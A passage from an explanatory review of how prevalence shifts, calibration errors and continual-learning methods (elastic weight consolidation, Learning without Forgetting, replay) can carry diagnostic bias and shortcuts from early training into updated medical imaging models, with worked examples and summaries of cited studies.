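The formula assumes that sick patients' images look the same in both places, and that healthy patients' images do too. A new scanner or a difference in how advanced the disease is breaks this assumption. For instance, regions may refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of an illness (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023, *No Fair Lunch*). Patients at a screening clinic usually have milder disease than those at a referral hospital, so the sensitivity in the example might also fall below 90%, and no adjustment for prevalence would restore it.

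### A wrong disease rate for one group

The same arithmetic can apply to a single group of patients. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, point out that ordinary training tends to calibrate each group to its own prevalence in the training data. Suppose a group's prevalence was 5% in the initial training set but is really 15%. The group's z values are then about 1.2 too low. A patient whose true probability of disease is 50% scores about 0.23, and a threshold of 0.50 misses that patient and everyone else in the group whose true probability is between 50% and 77%. The ranking within the group is unchanged, so its AUC does not reveal the error.

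This happens in full only if the patient's group can be identified from the image. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) expresses a model's score as an average of the scores that would suit each group, weighted by the probability, given the image, that the patient belongs to that group. In tests on eleven combinations of dataset and patient attribute, the AUC for recognising the group ranged from 0.642 to 0.986. A wrong disease rate for a group could therefore do serious harm in one kind of imaging and little in another.

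The chest X-ray models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested have error rates consistent with this mechanism. Among Boston patients under 40, the models flagged a median of 13% of images without the finding and 50% of images with it for Hispanic patients, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients. The study did not identify the cause, and the figures do not show that the models had learned a wrong rate. If Hispanic patients in this age group really had less disease, a perfectly calibrated model that recognised the group would also flag a smaller share of them, both among those with the disease and among those without it.

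### What an update can leave behind

The last layer computes z as a weighted sum of the network's features plus a constant, called the bias term in a purely mathematical sense. Much of logit(π) can end up in this constant. During an update, the standard training procedure adjusts the constant in small steps until the average score equals the prevalence in the new data. With Adam, a common optimiser, each step is at most roughly the size of the learning rate. At a rate of 0.0001, which Kina and Petersen used for their final layers, 1,000 steps move the constant by about 0.1 at most, while going from 30% to 5% prevalence requires a change of 2.1.

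The other weights also change, and together they can lower all the scores much faster than the constant can alone. Researchers do not seem to have measured how much the old prevalence still affects an imaging model's scores after a short fine-tune. Developers can check a model by comparing its average score with the disease rate in a representative sample of new patients.

The opposite error can come from a calibration map, a small function fitted after training that converts a network's raw scores into probabilities. Suppose the first version's map subtracts 2.1 from z to adapt a network trained at 30% prevalence to a clinic at 5%. The developers later fine-tune the network on the clinic's own patients until its raw scores fit the 5% rate. If they leave the old map in the software, it corrects for the lower prevalence a second time, and a patient with a true probability of 50% gets a score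 of 0.11.

An old threshold can also become unsuitable when a model is retrained. In a model calibrated to 30% prevalence, images that score 0.50 are 2.3 times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones. In a model calibrated to 5%, they are 19 times as common. If developers retrain at the lower prevalence but keep the threshold at 0.50, the model flags an image only on much stronger evidence and therefore misses more disease.

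Whether the old threshold is wrong depends on how the developers chose it. If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag everyone whose probability of disease exceeds 10%. This holds at any prevalence, as long as the scores are calibrated. A threshold tuned on the first hospital's patients may not be the best one where prevalence differs.

### Updates that add diseases

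In a class-incremental update, the imbalance is between old and new diseases. The developers may have thousands of images of the new disease but only a small stored sample of each old one. The network then learns that the old diseases are rare and tends to label images of them as the new disease.

In *Addressing Imbalance for Class Incremental Learning in Medical Image Classification*, Hao, Ni and colleagues (2024) use logit adjustment, which builds the prevalence formula into training. During training, they add ln(r) to the network's output for each disease, where r is that disease's share of the current training images. With 1,000 images of a new disease and 20 of an old one, the added terms favour the new disease by ln(50), or about 3.9. Because these terms account for the difference in frequency, the network's own outputs don't have to. The terms are dropped when the model is used, leaving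 outputs that assume all diseases are about equally common. A clinic where some diseases are much rarer than others would still have to adjust the outputs for its own disease rates.

Hao and colleagues tested the method on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 skin lesion images. The network first learned three types of lesion, then two more in each of two updates, with 20 stored images of each old type. The method raised average accuracy from 67.6% to 83.6%, though part of this gain may come from an extra factor that further favours the old diseases. When the training procedure already included another method for keeping old and new diseases apart, logit adjustment alone raised accuracy from 80.2% to 83.1%. The researchers did not compare groups of patients.

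Balancing the diseases can also worsen a model's performance on some of them. In *FedMedICL*, Alhamoud, Ghunaim and colleagues (2024) simulated the arrival of COVID-19 at five hospitals that trained a model together without exchanging images. In three of the hospitals, the share of patients with COVID-19 rose from 0% to 10%, 50% and then 90% over four stages. Models trained on equal numbers of each diagnosis quickly learned to detect COVID-19 but forgot earlier diseases. Models also trained on stored older images kept their performance on those diseases but were poor at detecting COVID-19 early in the outbreak.

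### Adjusting a model to a clinic's prevalence

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect of leaving prevalence shifts uncorrected. They trained networks for 30 public imaging tasks, including colonoscopy, X-ray and microscopy, and tested them on image sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration errors generally grew as the class frequencies in the test set diverged from those in the development data.

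Temperature scaling, a popular correction, did not solve the problem because it only divides z by a constant and cannot add the missing offset. Godau and colleagues added an offset for each class and fitted it by weighting each class by its expected prevalence at the clinic divided by its prevalence in the calibration data. This kept the calibration error close to zero throughout the tested range. The harm from wrong decisions, counting all errors as equally harmful, fell by an average of 25%. Thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over to sets with a different prevalence, and neither did performance figures. Without recalibration, the F1 score changed by as much as 0.46 between the development and deployment sets.

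The researchers recommend that a clinic first estimate its disease prevalence, then recalibrate the model, choose a performance measure that uses the local prevalence, and derive the threshold from the costs of errors. These steps need no newly labelled images, though they consider a final test on local data indispensable. Small random errors in the estimated prevalence did little harm.

The experiment favoured the method in one respect. Godau and colleagues changed the prevalence by drawing different numbers of images from the same collections, so sick patients' images were guaranteed to look alike before and after the change. A real move to another hospital often brings different equipment and a different range of severity. Still, the correction takes little effort, and few developers seem to use it. Godau and colleagues examined 53 papers that used the same datasets and found one that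 explicitly mentioned recalibration. Jaspers and colleagues name only two of the eleven teams in the Barrett's oesophagus competition as having explicitly recalibrated their models.

### Estimating prevalence without diagnoses

A clinic can take its disease prevalence from medical records or epidemiological studies, though records may reflect the model's own earlier decisions. It can also estimate prevalence from the model's output on new, unlabelled images. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes two main approaches to this kind of estimation.

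One approach uses the model's known error rates to estimate π′. If the model flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, the share of all patients it flags is 0.9π′ + 0.1(1 − π′). If it flags 14% of a clinic's patients, then π′ is (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 5%.

The other approach, expectation-maximisation, works from the scores. It starts with the training prevalence, corrects every score with the formula, and uses the average corrected score as the new prevalence estimate. It repeats this until the estimate stops changing. Earlier comparisons favoured this approach when the scores were well calibrated. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) warns that if the model is miscalibrated, the estimate may not approach the true prevalence, however many images are available. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* proposes a newer method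 that outperformed expectation-maximisation, but only on handwritten digits and small everyday photographs.

*Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), a follow-up to the study by Godau and colleagues, also covers 30 medical tasks and concludes that such estimates can be accurate and reliable. That depends on the scanner staying the same, as Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) found in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*. They trained small networks to recognise dividing cells in breast cancer slides from two scanners and tested them on slides from a third. On one unseen scanner, a network labelled 21% of the candidate cells as dividing, but the true share was 35%. The estimation methods, including both main approaches, gave 4 to 9% because they treated the scanner's effect on the scores as a fall in prevalence. Correcting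 with such estimates lowered F1 scores, averaged over the three scanners, from between 0.70 and 0.73 to between 0.52 and 0.55.

Gao and colleagues also tried adjusting the threshold so that the network flagged the same share of cells as on the old scanners. This worked fairly well until they changed the prevalence. Their own method runs the network and a large foundation model on a few unlabelled images from the new scanner, then shifts the network's scores until they agree with the large model's. With five images, the F1 score was within 0.005 of the score from a threshold chosen with labels. The method assumes that the new scanner does not affect the large model. If the large model's scores were too low for one group of patients, the small network would probably acquire the same error.

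A clinic can avoid this problem by checking the diagnoses of a random sample of patients. With 400 patients, it can estimate a prevalence of 5% to within about 2 percentage points, whichever scanner it uses. But a group that makes up a sixth of the sample has only about 67 patients. At the same prevalence, three or four of them would be sick, which is too few for a useful estimate of the group's own rate.

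### The dispute over group disease rates

Even when the recorded rates are accurate, researchers disagree about whether a model should give different scores to groups with different disease rates. Jones and colleagues argue that it should in the case of Alzheimer's disease, for which age is a recognised risk factor. A model that detects age in a brain scan and raises its score accordingly uses real information, as a doctor would, and forcing it to ignore age would make its predictions worse. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues more generally against preventing a model from recognising groups whose disease rates differ. If a disease is more common in one group, signs of the disease are also clues to the group, so removing every clue to the group also removes diagnostic information.

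In another example from Jones and colleagues, a collection of skin images includes only patients who can get to a dermatology clinic. Because access varies by race, the disease rates recorded in the collection partly reflect access to care. A model that learns these rates will underdiagnose or overdiagnose some groups when used in a place where access is more equal.

Researchers who regard group information as a shortcut try to remove it. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), the preprint of *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that such methods narrowed gaps in error rates between groups, with little loss of AUC, on data similar to the training data. On data from elsewhere, the models with the best balance of fairness and accuracy often lost that advantage. One reason could be that each group's disease rate differs between hospitals.

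Kina and Petersen propose recalibrating each group separately as if all groups had the same disease rate, which removes the effect of training prevalence but leaves the group recognisable. They tested this on the chest drain shortcut, with training data in which three quarters of the images with a collapsed lung showed a drain. The original network had an AUC of 0.995 on test images that fitted the shortcut (collapsed lungs with a drain and other lungs without one). On images with the reverse pattern its AUC was 0.23, far worse than guessing. After recalibration it was 0.73 on both. The network had therefore learned real signs of a collapsed lung, but the difference in prevalence had outweighed them.

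The test set had only 100 images, and the method requires someone to record whether each patient has a drain. The correction seems to have gone too far with two foundation models, whose AUC ended up higher on images that contradicted the shortcut than on images that fitted it. Kina and Petersen suggest that equalising prevalence may also be a better aim for demographic groups, but they did not test this.

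A drain is also an easier case than age or race, because few people would want a diagnosis of a collapsed lung to depend on whether treatment has begun. If two groups have disease rates of 5% and 15%, scores that assume the same rate for both won't match every patient's actual risk. Kina and Petersen cite proofs that, apart from special cases, no model can be calibrated in both groups and also give the two groups equal average scores among sick patients and among healthy patients. Developers have to choose between these aims, and their choice affects whether they should use a separate threshold for each group.

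The decision depends on why the rates differ, and Jones and colleagues stress that developers can't tell why from the data alone. If a group's recorded rate is 5% and its true rate is 15%, many of its sick patients might never have reached the hospital, or doctors might have missed the disease in two out of three sick patients. Suppose doctors missed cases at random and the model recognises the group. It then learns to predict a recorded diagnosis, which is only a third as likely as the disease. A patient with a 50% chance of having the disease scores 0.17, compared with 0.23 if the low rate came from sick patients not reaching the hospital. Nobody in the group can score above 0.33, yet the scores look perfectly calibrated against the hospital's records. Correcting for prevalence would raise the 0.17 only to about 0.40, because the images labelled healthy include sick patients, which violates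 the formula's assumption. The developers would need better diagnoses, for example from biopsies or from a study that tests everyone in the group.

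## Why further training can leave early associations in place

An old disease rate can persist after an update because training moves the model's constant term too slowly. An association with a scanner marking or a patient group can persist simply because the new images contain nothing that would change it. The evidence comes from controlled experiments, many of them on everyday photographs.

### A model with two features

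Suppose a model scores an image as

score = 0.6 × lesion + 0.4 × marking + b.

Lesion and marking are 1 when present and 0 when absent, and b is a constant. The model learned the 0.4 at a hospital where one scanner stamped a marking on its images and handled mostly sick patients. During an update, each training step changes a weight by

−(learning rate) × (score − label) × (value of the feature),

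averaged over a batch of new images, where the label is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. If the new hospital's scanners never stamp a marking, the feature's value is always 0, and so is the change. The 0.4 remains however long training lasts, and a test on the new hospital's images can't reveal it. The error appears only when a marked image turns up again, perhaps from a transferred patient, and scores 0.4 too high.

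If the marking appears on the new images independently of disease, it no longer helps to predict the label, and each step removes a roughly constant share of its weight. At 1% per step, the weight after n steps is 0.4 × 0.99ⁿ. The share is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of new images with the marking, so a rare marking loses its weight much more slowly. (This assumes that b keeps the average score right.)

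| Marking in the new images | Weight after 100 steps | Weight after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never present | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| On 1% of images, unrelated to disease | 0.384 | 0.328 |
| On half of images, unrelated to disease | 0.146 | 0.003 |

How much of an early association persists therefore depends on whether the old feature varies independently of disease in the new data, and on how long training runs. If a hospital stamps every image, the marking doesn't vary at all, so it has the same effect as the model's constant term, and training changes both by equal amounts. If their sum has to fall by 0.4, each falls by 0.2, and half of the model's dependence on the marking remains however long training continues.

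Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even unused ones. The shrinkage is usually slow. At the settings Lotfinia and colleagues used for pretraining, weight decay would shrink a weight by at most about 5% over 10,000 steps. Methods that deliberately hold old weights in place counteract this shrinkage.

Salman and colleagues make this argument more generally for linear models. Each training step adds a multiple of a new image to the weights, so fine-tuning cannot change the weights in any direction orthogonal to all the new images. A greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 values. If a linear model works directly on the pixels and is fine-tuned on 1,000 such images, its weights stay the same in at least 49,176 independent directions.

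### Fine-tuning deep networks on unbiased photographs

A deep network has no separate weight for a marking. Its early layers compute features that many later calculations use, so training on unmarked images can weaken or strengthen the response to the marking as a side effect. If developers retrain only the last layer, the network behaves like the linear model, except that its inputs are fixed features that may mix the marking with useful information.

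Salman and colleagues used a planted shortcut to test both ways of updating. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained a network on them, and fine-tuned it on other collections that contained no such squares. When they retrained only the last layer, adding the square to a test picture often made the network misclassify it. When they retrained all the layers, the effect was weaker but still present. In another test on one collection, most other network designs were less affected by the square after full retraining. The number of original pictures with the square had no clear effect on how much of the bias transferred.

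The researchers then put the square on randomly chosen pictures in the new data, so it no longer predicted anything. Retraining all the layers removed the bias, as we would expect from the two-feature model, but retraining only the last layer did not remove it completely.

A more natural bias was harder to remove. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones, using pictures in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 faces with equal numbers of old and young men and women. It still relied on gender more than a network first trained on balanced data did, even when fine-tuning could change all the layers. At the batch size they report, fine-tuning lasted only about 200 steps, so longer training might have removed more of the bias.

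Wang and Russakovsky found that early bias persisted less. They compared networks pretrained to recognise gender with networks pretrained on less gendered tasks, and fine-tuned both on 1,024 pictures to recognise 11 other facial attributes. The gender-trained network had a larger gap in false-positive rates between women and men for only four of the 11. The difference between the two starting points disappeared with about 512 fine-tuning pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. The bias from pretraining had more effect when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the new data, and when it was harder to recognise than gender.

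Wang and Russakovsky suggest that freezing layers led Salman and colleagues to a different conclusion. Freezing can't be the whole explanation, since the gender bias in the age experiment also survived full retraining. Training settings may matter too, because Wang and Russakovsky searched for the best learning rate and weight decay, while Salman and colleagues used fixed values.

Under-representation in the first training data can also affect a model after further training. In another experiment, Wang and Russakovsky treated two attributes, such as blond and brown hair, as two varieties of one category. They pretrained one network on each variety and fine-tuned both on 128 pictures in which the two varieties were equally common. On a given variety, the network pretrained without it had an AUC about 0.12 lower than the network pretrained on it. The medical equivalent would be a small, balanced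 update to a model whose initial training set lacked one group of patients, but an experiment on faces can't show how large that effect would be.

### Lasting effects of early training

Depth can slow the learning of new features as well as the loss of old ones. In a two-layer network, the effective weight of a feature can be the product of two weights, a × b. Each training step changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a. If the initial training set contained no fine detail and left both weights at 0.01, each begins to change at only a hundredth of the speed of a single weight. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that early faults in the data do the most harm even in networks with only linear layers, and that the harm grows with the number of layers.

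Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested the effect of poor early images. They blurred small photographs by shrinking them from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again. They trained a network on the blurred pictures, then gave it 160 passes through the sharp originals. If the blurred stage had lasted more than 40 to 60 passes, the network never matched one trained only on sharp pictures, and in the worst cases it made three times as many errors.

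Networks recovered fully from early training on upside-down pictures or with shuffled labels, and early training on pure noise did less damage than early training on blurred pictures. Achille and colleagues explain that noise contains no information about the photographs, while blurred pictures lead a network to learn that fine detail does not exist. By analogy, an initial training set of low-resolution scans might leave a medical model poor at finding small lesions.

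The damage depends partly on the learning rate. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) reproduced the blur experiment and found that most of the damage disappeared when the learning rate was reset to its original high value at the switch to sharp images. In ordinary training the rate falls over time, and developers often fine-tune at a low rate to preserve what the model has already learned, which also preserves its early faults.

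Pawlak also found that, at moderate severity, early changes in brightness caused no lasting loss of accuracy, blur lowered it by less than 2 percentage points, and pixelation and JPEG compression lowered it more. When only some classes had poor images early on, later errors were concentrated in those classes, and high overall accuracy could hide them. The same pattern could arise in a medical dataset if most images of one disease came from an older machine.

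Early training data can have a lasting effect on a network even when they are unbiased. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on a random half of a photograph collection and then continued training on the whole collection, a procedure called a warm start. One such network classified 74.4% of new pictures correctly, compared with 78.0% for a network trained on the whole collection from the beginning, although both fitted their training pictures equally well. Logistic regression, which has only one layer of weights, lost almost no accuracy from a warm start.

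Some settings closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting again. The final weights in these networks had little correlation with the starting weights, so the networks seem to have caught up by losing most of what they had learned. Ash and Adams did not measure differences between groups, but their experiment shows that adding all the missing data later isn't always equivalent to having it from the start.

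### A new shortcut with each dataset

Each hospital's data can contain its own shortcut, so an incremental model may be trained on several in turn. Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024) reproduced this in *Where is the Truth?* with computer-generated pictures of simple objects. The correct rule was that a picture is positive if it contains both a sphere and a small cube. Each of the three training sets also had a shortcut, a type of object that appeared in every positive picture and no negative ones. It was a blue object in one set, a metal object in another and a large object in the third. The researchers then tested the models on pictures in which none of the shortcuts worked.

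In one version of the experiment, each shortcut was reliable only in its own set. Blue objects, for example, appeared in both positive and negative pictures in the other sets.

| Training | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|
| All three sets together from the start | 95.7% |
| One set after another, keeping all earlier pictures | 72.6% |
| One set after another, using only the newest pictures | 50.0% |

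Guessing would give 50%. The model trained only on the newest pictures was also no better than guessing on the first two sets, so it had lost its old shortcuts without learning the correct rule. By the end, the model that kept all earlier pictures had seen the same data as the one trained on everything together, but it did worse because it had begun with a solution based on blue objects. The result depends on the type of model. A system that first identifies the objects and their properties scored almost the same with accumulated data (69.9%) as with joint training (70.8%).

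In another version, each shortcut appeared only in its own training set. Joint training then failed too, with 50.0% accuracy, because the rule "blue, metal or large" worked for all three sets. Pooling data from several hospitals and retraining from scratch could fail in the same way if each hospital's shortcut is absent from the others' images. Real shortcuts are rarely this perfect, so a medical model has more chance to learn the actual signs of disease.

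### Persistence in medical models

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked inside a network for associations that persist through further training. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and components called attention heads determine how much each patch contributes to later calculations. In a network pretrained on everyday photographs, one head gave more than twice as much weight to the top-left corner as to the centre in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. Hospitals often print text in that corner. After the researchers fine-tuned all the layers on chest X-rays, the head still gave the corner more than twice the weight of the centre in 121 of those 123 images.

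This persistence may not affect diagnoses. Disabling the same head in a chest X-ray classifier changed 10 of 200 predictions, and the changes were no more common for images on which the head gave more weight to the corner. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but it is equally possible that the classifier makes little use of the text. The head came from training on everyday photographs, so it may be a general detector of contrast near the image edge rather than a shortcut learned from a hospital's images.

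*Transfer Learning Can Introduce Bias* (Salmani and Lewis, 2024) compared a network pretrained on ImageNet with the same design trained from scratch, using both to classify brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. The pretrained network was only slightly more accurate overall, and its accuracy differed more between the sexes and between age groups. Its pretrained features may have suited some patients' scans better than others'. It can't simply have copied a link between sex and Alzheimer's disease from ImageNet, which contains no labelled brain scans.

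### Balanced and skewed pretraining on chest CT

In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) make the most direct medical comparison of starting points. They fine-tuned an image generator to produce artificial chest CT slices for a given sex, age group and diagnosis (COVID-19 or normal), then used it to make two pretraining sets. The matched set had 58,499 slices and copied the patient mix of the real training data. The balanced set had 40,000 slices, with 2,000 for each combination of sex, age group (five in total) and diagnosis.

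The researchers pretrained the same type of classifier on each set and then fine-tuned all versions on between 1% and 100% of the real training data. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and FN count the diseased cases that the model flags and misses, and FP and TN count the healthy cases that it flags and clears. A perfect model has an MCC of 1, and guessing gives about 0. Two groups can have similar MCCs despite a large gap in sensitivity. In the invented example with groups A and B at the start, the MCC is 0.62 for A and 0.61 for B, but the model misses 10% of diseased cases in A and 30% in B.

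The classifiers with matched pretraining stayed about 0.12 MCC below those with balanced pretraining, whether they were fine-tuned on 1% of the real data or all of it. That figure seems to refer to the mean across the ten combinations of sex and age, not to the gap between them. Ibrahim and colleagues also compared balanced pretraining with other ways of using the data:

| Training data | Mean MCC across groups | MCC in the worst group |
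|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A balanced subset of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 40,000 balanced synthetic and 500 real slices together | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 balanced synthetic slices, then 585 real ones | 0.81 or 0.83 | 0.52 |

The paper gives both values for the mean in the last row. Using all the real slices instead of 585 added only about 0.06, so the starting point mattered more than the amount of fine-tuning data. Training on the synthetic and real slices in sequence also worked much better than mixing them. In the mixture, synthetic slices outnumbered real ones 80 to 1, and the real ones had little influence.

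The researchers appear to have tested the classifiers on the same 62,829 real slices, from 644 patients, that they used to fine-tune the generator. This seriously weakens the comparison with real-only training, because the synthetic images could have carried details of the test patients into pretraining, an advantage the real-only classifiers did not have. The claim that 1% of the real data is enough also leaves out the tens of thousands of real slices needed to train the generator. The comparison between balanced and matched pretraining is less affected, because both pretraining sets came from the same generator.

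That comparison is limited because the balanced set differed from the matched set in disease prevalence as well as patient mix, with equal numbers of COVID-19 and normal slices in every group. The matched classifiers also did worse than the real-only one at every amount of fine-tuning, although all of them learned from the same mix of patients. Skew in the patient mix can't explain this, so some other fault must have persisted, perhaps from the synthetic images. Fine-tuning used a tenth of the original learning rate, which would have made any early fault harder to correct.

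The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that the benefit of a balanced first stage can survive skewed updates. They did not test whether balanced updates would correct the harm of a skewed first stage. The matched classifiers were fine-tuned only on real data with the same skew as the matched set.

However, starting with balanced data doesn't always remove a gap. Lotfinia and colleagues tested race-balanced pretraining on chest X-rays and still found significant racial differences in false-positive rates. The later training data in that study were also unbalanced.

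### When the best update depends on the starting model

The composition of the new data matters too, and its effect can depend on the starting model. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned foundation models to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They used images from either patients under 60 or patients aged 60 and over, and also trained a version of some models on both age groups. Within each comparison, the versions had equal numbers of images with and without the disease.

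On chest X-rays, the researchers compared EVA-X, pretrained on chest X-rays, with DINOv3, pretrained on general images. They measured average precision, which summarises the share of a model's flags that are correct across all thresholds. With 100 images of enlarged hearts, EVA-X scored about 0.05 higher after training on older patients than after training on younger ones. With 500, it scored slightly higher after training on younger patients. DINOv3's results shifted the other way, in favour of training on older patients. On retinal photographs, the results of both the specialist and the general model shifted in favour of training on older patients as the number of diseased examples grew.

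Training on mixed age groups wasn't always best. With 100 images of enlarged hearts, EVA-X had an average precision of 0.54 after mixed training, compared with 0.60 after training on younger patients alone. With 500 images, the difference was no longer significant. Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues added diseased images while keeping the number of healthy ones fixed, so prevalence rose along with the amount of data. Their confidence intervals also leave out the variation between training runs, which can be large with so few examples.

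The study varied the fine-tuning data but not the patient mix in pretraining, so it cannot measure inherited bias. It does suggest that an update that narrowed a gap in one model may not do the same in another. In the notation G(I, U), the effect of the updates U can depend on the initial training set I, so the inherited part of a gap may grow or shrink depending on the update.

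## How methods that prevent forgetting also preserve bias

Under plain fine-tuning, an early association persists mainly because the new images don't contradict it, or because training stops too soon. A method that prevents forgetting can preserve an association even when the new images contradict it, because it protects whatever the old model relied on, whether that was a real sign of disease or a shortcut. Depending on the method, the new model inherits the bias from the old weights, the old model's scores or the old images.

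Bias can transfer between training stages in two directions. In forward bias transfer, bias from an earlier stage affects what the model learns later. In backward bias transfer, a biased update harms the model's performance on what it learned earlier. The evidence for both comes from controlled experiments, mostly on everyday photographs.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which lets every weight change during an update but penalises changes to the important ones. The network minimises

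L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here L_new is the error on the new images, θᵢ is one of the weights, θᵢ* is its value in the old model, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the old model's predictions were to that weight. To compute it, developers run old images through the old model, take the derivative of the log-probability of each image's label with respect to the weight, and average the squared derivatives over the images.

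Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the EWC penalty to a spring that is stiffer for more important weights. When they gave every weight the same stiffness, the network could not learn the new task properly. *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion* (2021) applied EWC to a medical imaging model during fine-tuning on a second dataset, and *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) still describes the method.

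The calculation of F does not distinguish signs of disease from shortcuts. If the old model scored images partly by a scanner marking, changing the weight on that marking would have changed many scores, so EWC treats that weight as important.

In the two-feature model, the marking had a weight of 0.4. Suppose that at the new hospital the marking has nothing to do with disease, so the weight should fall to zero. For this one weight, w, the loss is

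(s/2)w² + (k/2)(w − 0.4)²,

where s is how strongly the new images pull the weight towards zero and k = λF is the stiffness of the spring. At the minimum, sw + k(w − 0.4) = 0, which gives

w = 0.4k/(s + k).

If the two pulls are equal, w is 0.2 and half of the shortcut remains. If the spring is nine times as strong, w is 0.36. Longer training doesn't help, because the weight is already at the value that minimizes the combined loss. In plain fine-tuning, k is zero, so the weight would eventually fall to zero.

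In the two-feature model, s equals p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of new images with the marking. With k = 0.25, the remaining weight is 0.20 if half of the new images have the marking and 0.38 if 1% do. If none do, s is zero and the weight stays at 0.4 with or without EWC, so EWC preserves the bias only when the new images could otherwise have corrected it.

EWC could also create a disparity, because F is an average over the old images. If one old image in six came from group B, a weight that matters only for group B gets a sixth of the importance it would have if all the images came from that group. The update can change that weight more freely, so the model may lose its ability to diagnose group B sooner than its ability to diagnose group A.

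### Training on the old model's answers

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) preserves the old model's outputs instead of its weights. As Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, describe it, developers first run every new image through the old model and record its probabilities for the old tasks. They then add outputs for the new task, train those outputs alone for a while, and finally train the whole network to minimise

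L = L_new + λ₀ × L_old, with L_old = −Σ y′ log ŷ′.

L_new compares the network's new outputs with the true labels. L_old compares its current probabilities for the old tasks, ŷ, with the recorded ones, y. The primes mean that both sets are first softened by taking square roots and rescaling them to add up to 1, which makes small probabilities count for more. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. Li and Hoiem set λ₀ to 1 in most of their experiments.

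The scores that LwF records include the old model's bias. For example, the shortcut described earlier lowers a group B patient's score from 0.50 to 0.38, and LwF makes 0.38 the target for that patient's image. When an update adds diseases, the new images have no labels for the old diseases, so the training data has no label to correct the target.

If the new images do have labels for the same disease, the model is trained to match both the labels and the old scores. In the one-weight example, both terms are now computed on the new images, and the result is w = 0.4λ₀/(1 + λ₀). With λ₀ = 1, half of the shortcut remains no matter how common the marking is at the new hospital, as long as some images have it and some don't. But under EWC, more of the shortcut remained when the marking was rare.

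LwF can only preserve the old model's behaviour on the kinds of image used in the update. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that new images may represent the old task poorly. If the new hospital has few patients from group B, the recorded scores capture little of the old model's behaviour on that group, and the updated model's performance on it can improve or worsen.

Pseudo-labelling, which turns the old model's scores into yes-or-no labels, can either enlarge or erase the effect of a shortcut. With the same shortcut in group B and a threshold of 0.50, a patient who should score 0.55 scores 0.43 and is labelled healthy for training. Another who should score 0.90 scores 0.85 and is still labelled positive, so the shortcut does not affect that label. The errors are therefore concentrated among borderline cases, which may include many patients with early disease.

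### Replaying stored images

Replay keeps a sample of old images and mixes them into later training. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019) tested a version in which each training step combines a batch of new images with an equally large batch from the memory. This limits forgetting even when the memory is tiny. On one set of everyday photographs, storing a single image per class raised final accuracy by about 15 percentage points over methods without a memory.

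In the one-weight example, the stored images replace the spring. They pull the marking's weight back towards 0.4 because the marking still predicts disease among them. Using equal numbers of stored and new images in each batch also gives the stored images disproportionate influence. With 100 stored images and 10,000 new ones, training uses each stored image 100 times as often as each new one.

A common way to fill the memory is reservoir sampling, which gives each of the n images seen so far the same chance of being kept, M/n for a memory of M images. The memory therefore has roughly the same patient mix as the data. *Time to Fake It* (Das, Böse and colleagues, 2026) found this outside medicine. It trained detectors of AI-generated faces on 11 datasets in turn, and the stored samples closely matched the demographic mix of the data.

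A random sample can still contain too few patients from a minority group. In the invented example at the start, 20 of the 1,200 patients were sick members of group B. A memory of 120 images would keep two of them on average, with about a one-in-eight chance of keeping none.

Other rules store equal numbers of images from each class, or the images closest to the class average. Storing equal numbers per diagnosis changes the disease rates in the memory but does not balance patient groups within each diagnosis. Storing the most typical images could further reduce the share of a group whose images look unusual. Chaudhry and colleagues found that reservoir sampling generally worked best, except when the memory had room for fewer than three images per class. Below that size, it tended to lose some early classes entirely, and a small patient group could disappear in the same way.

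### Freezing the old weights

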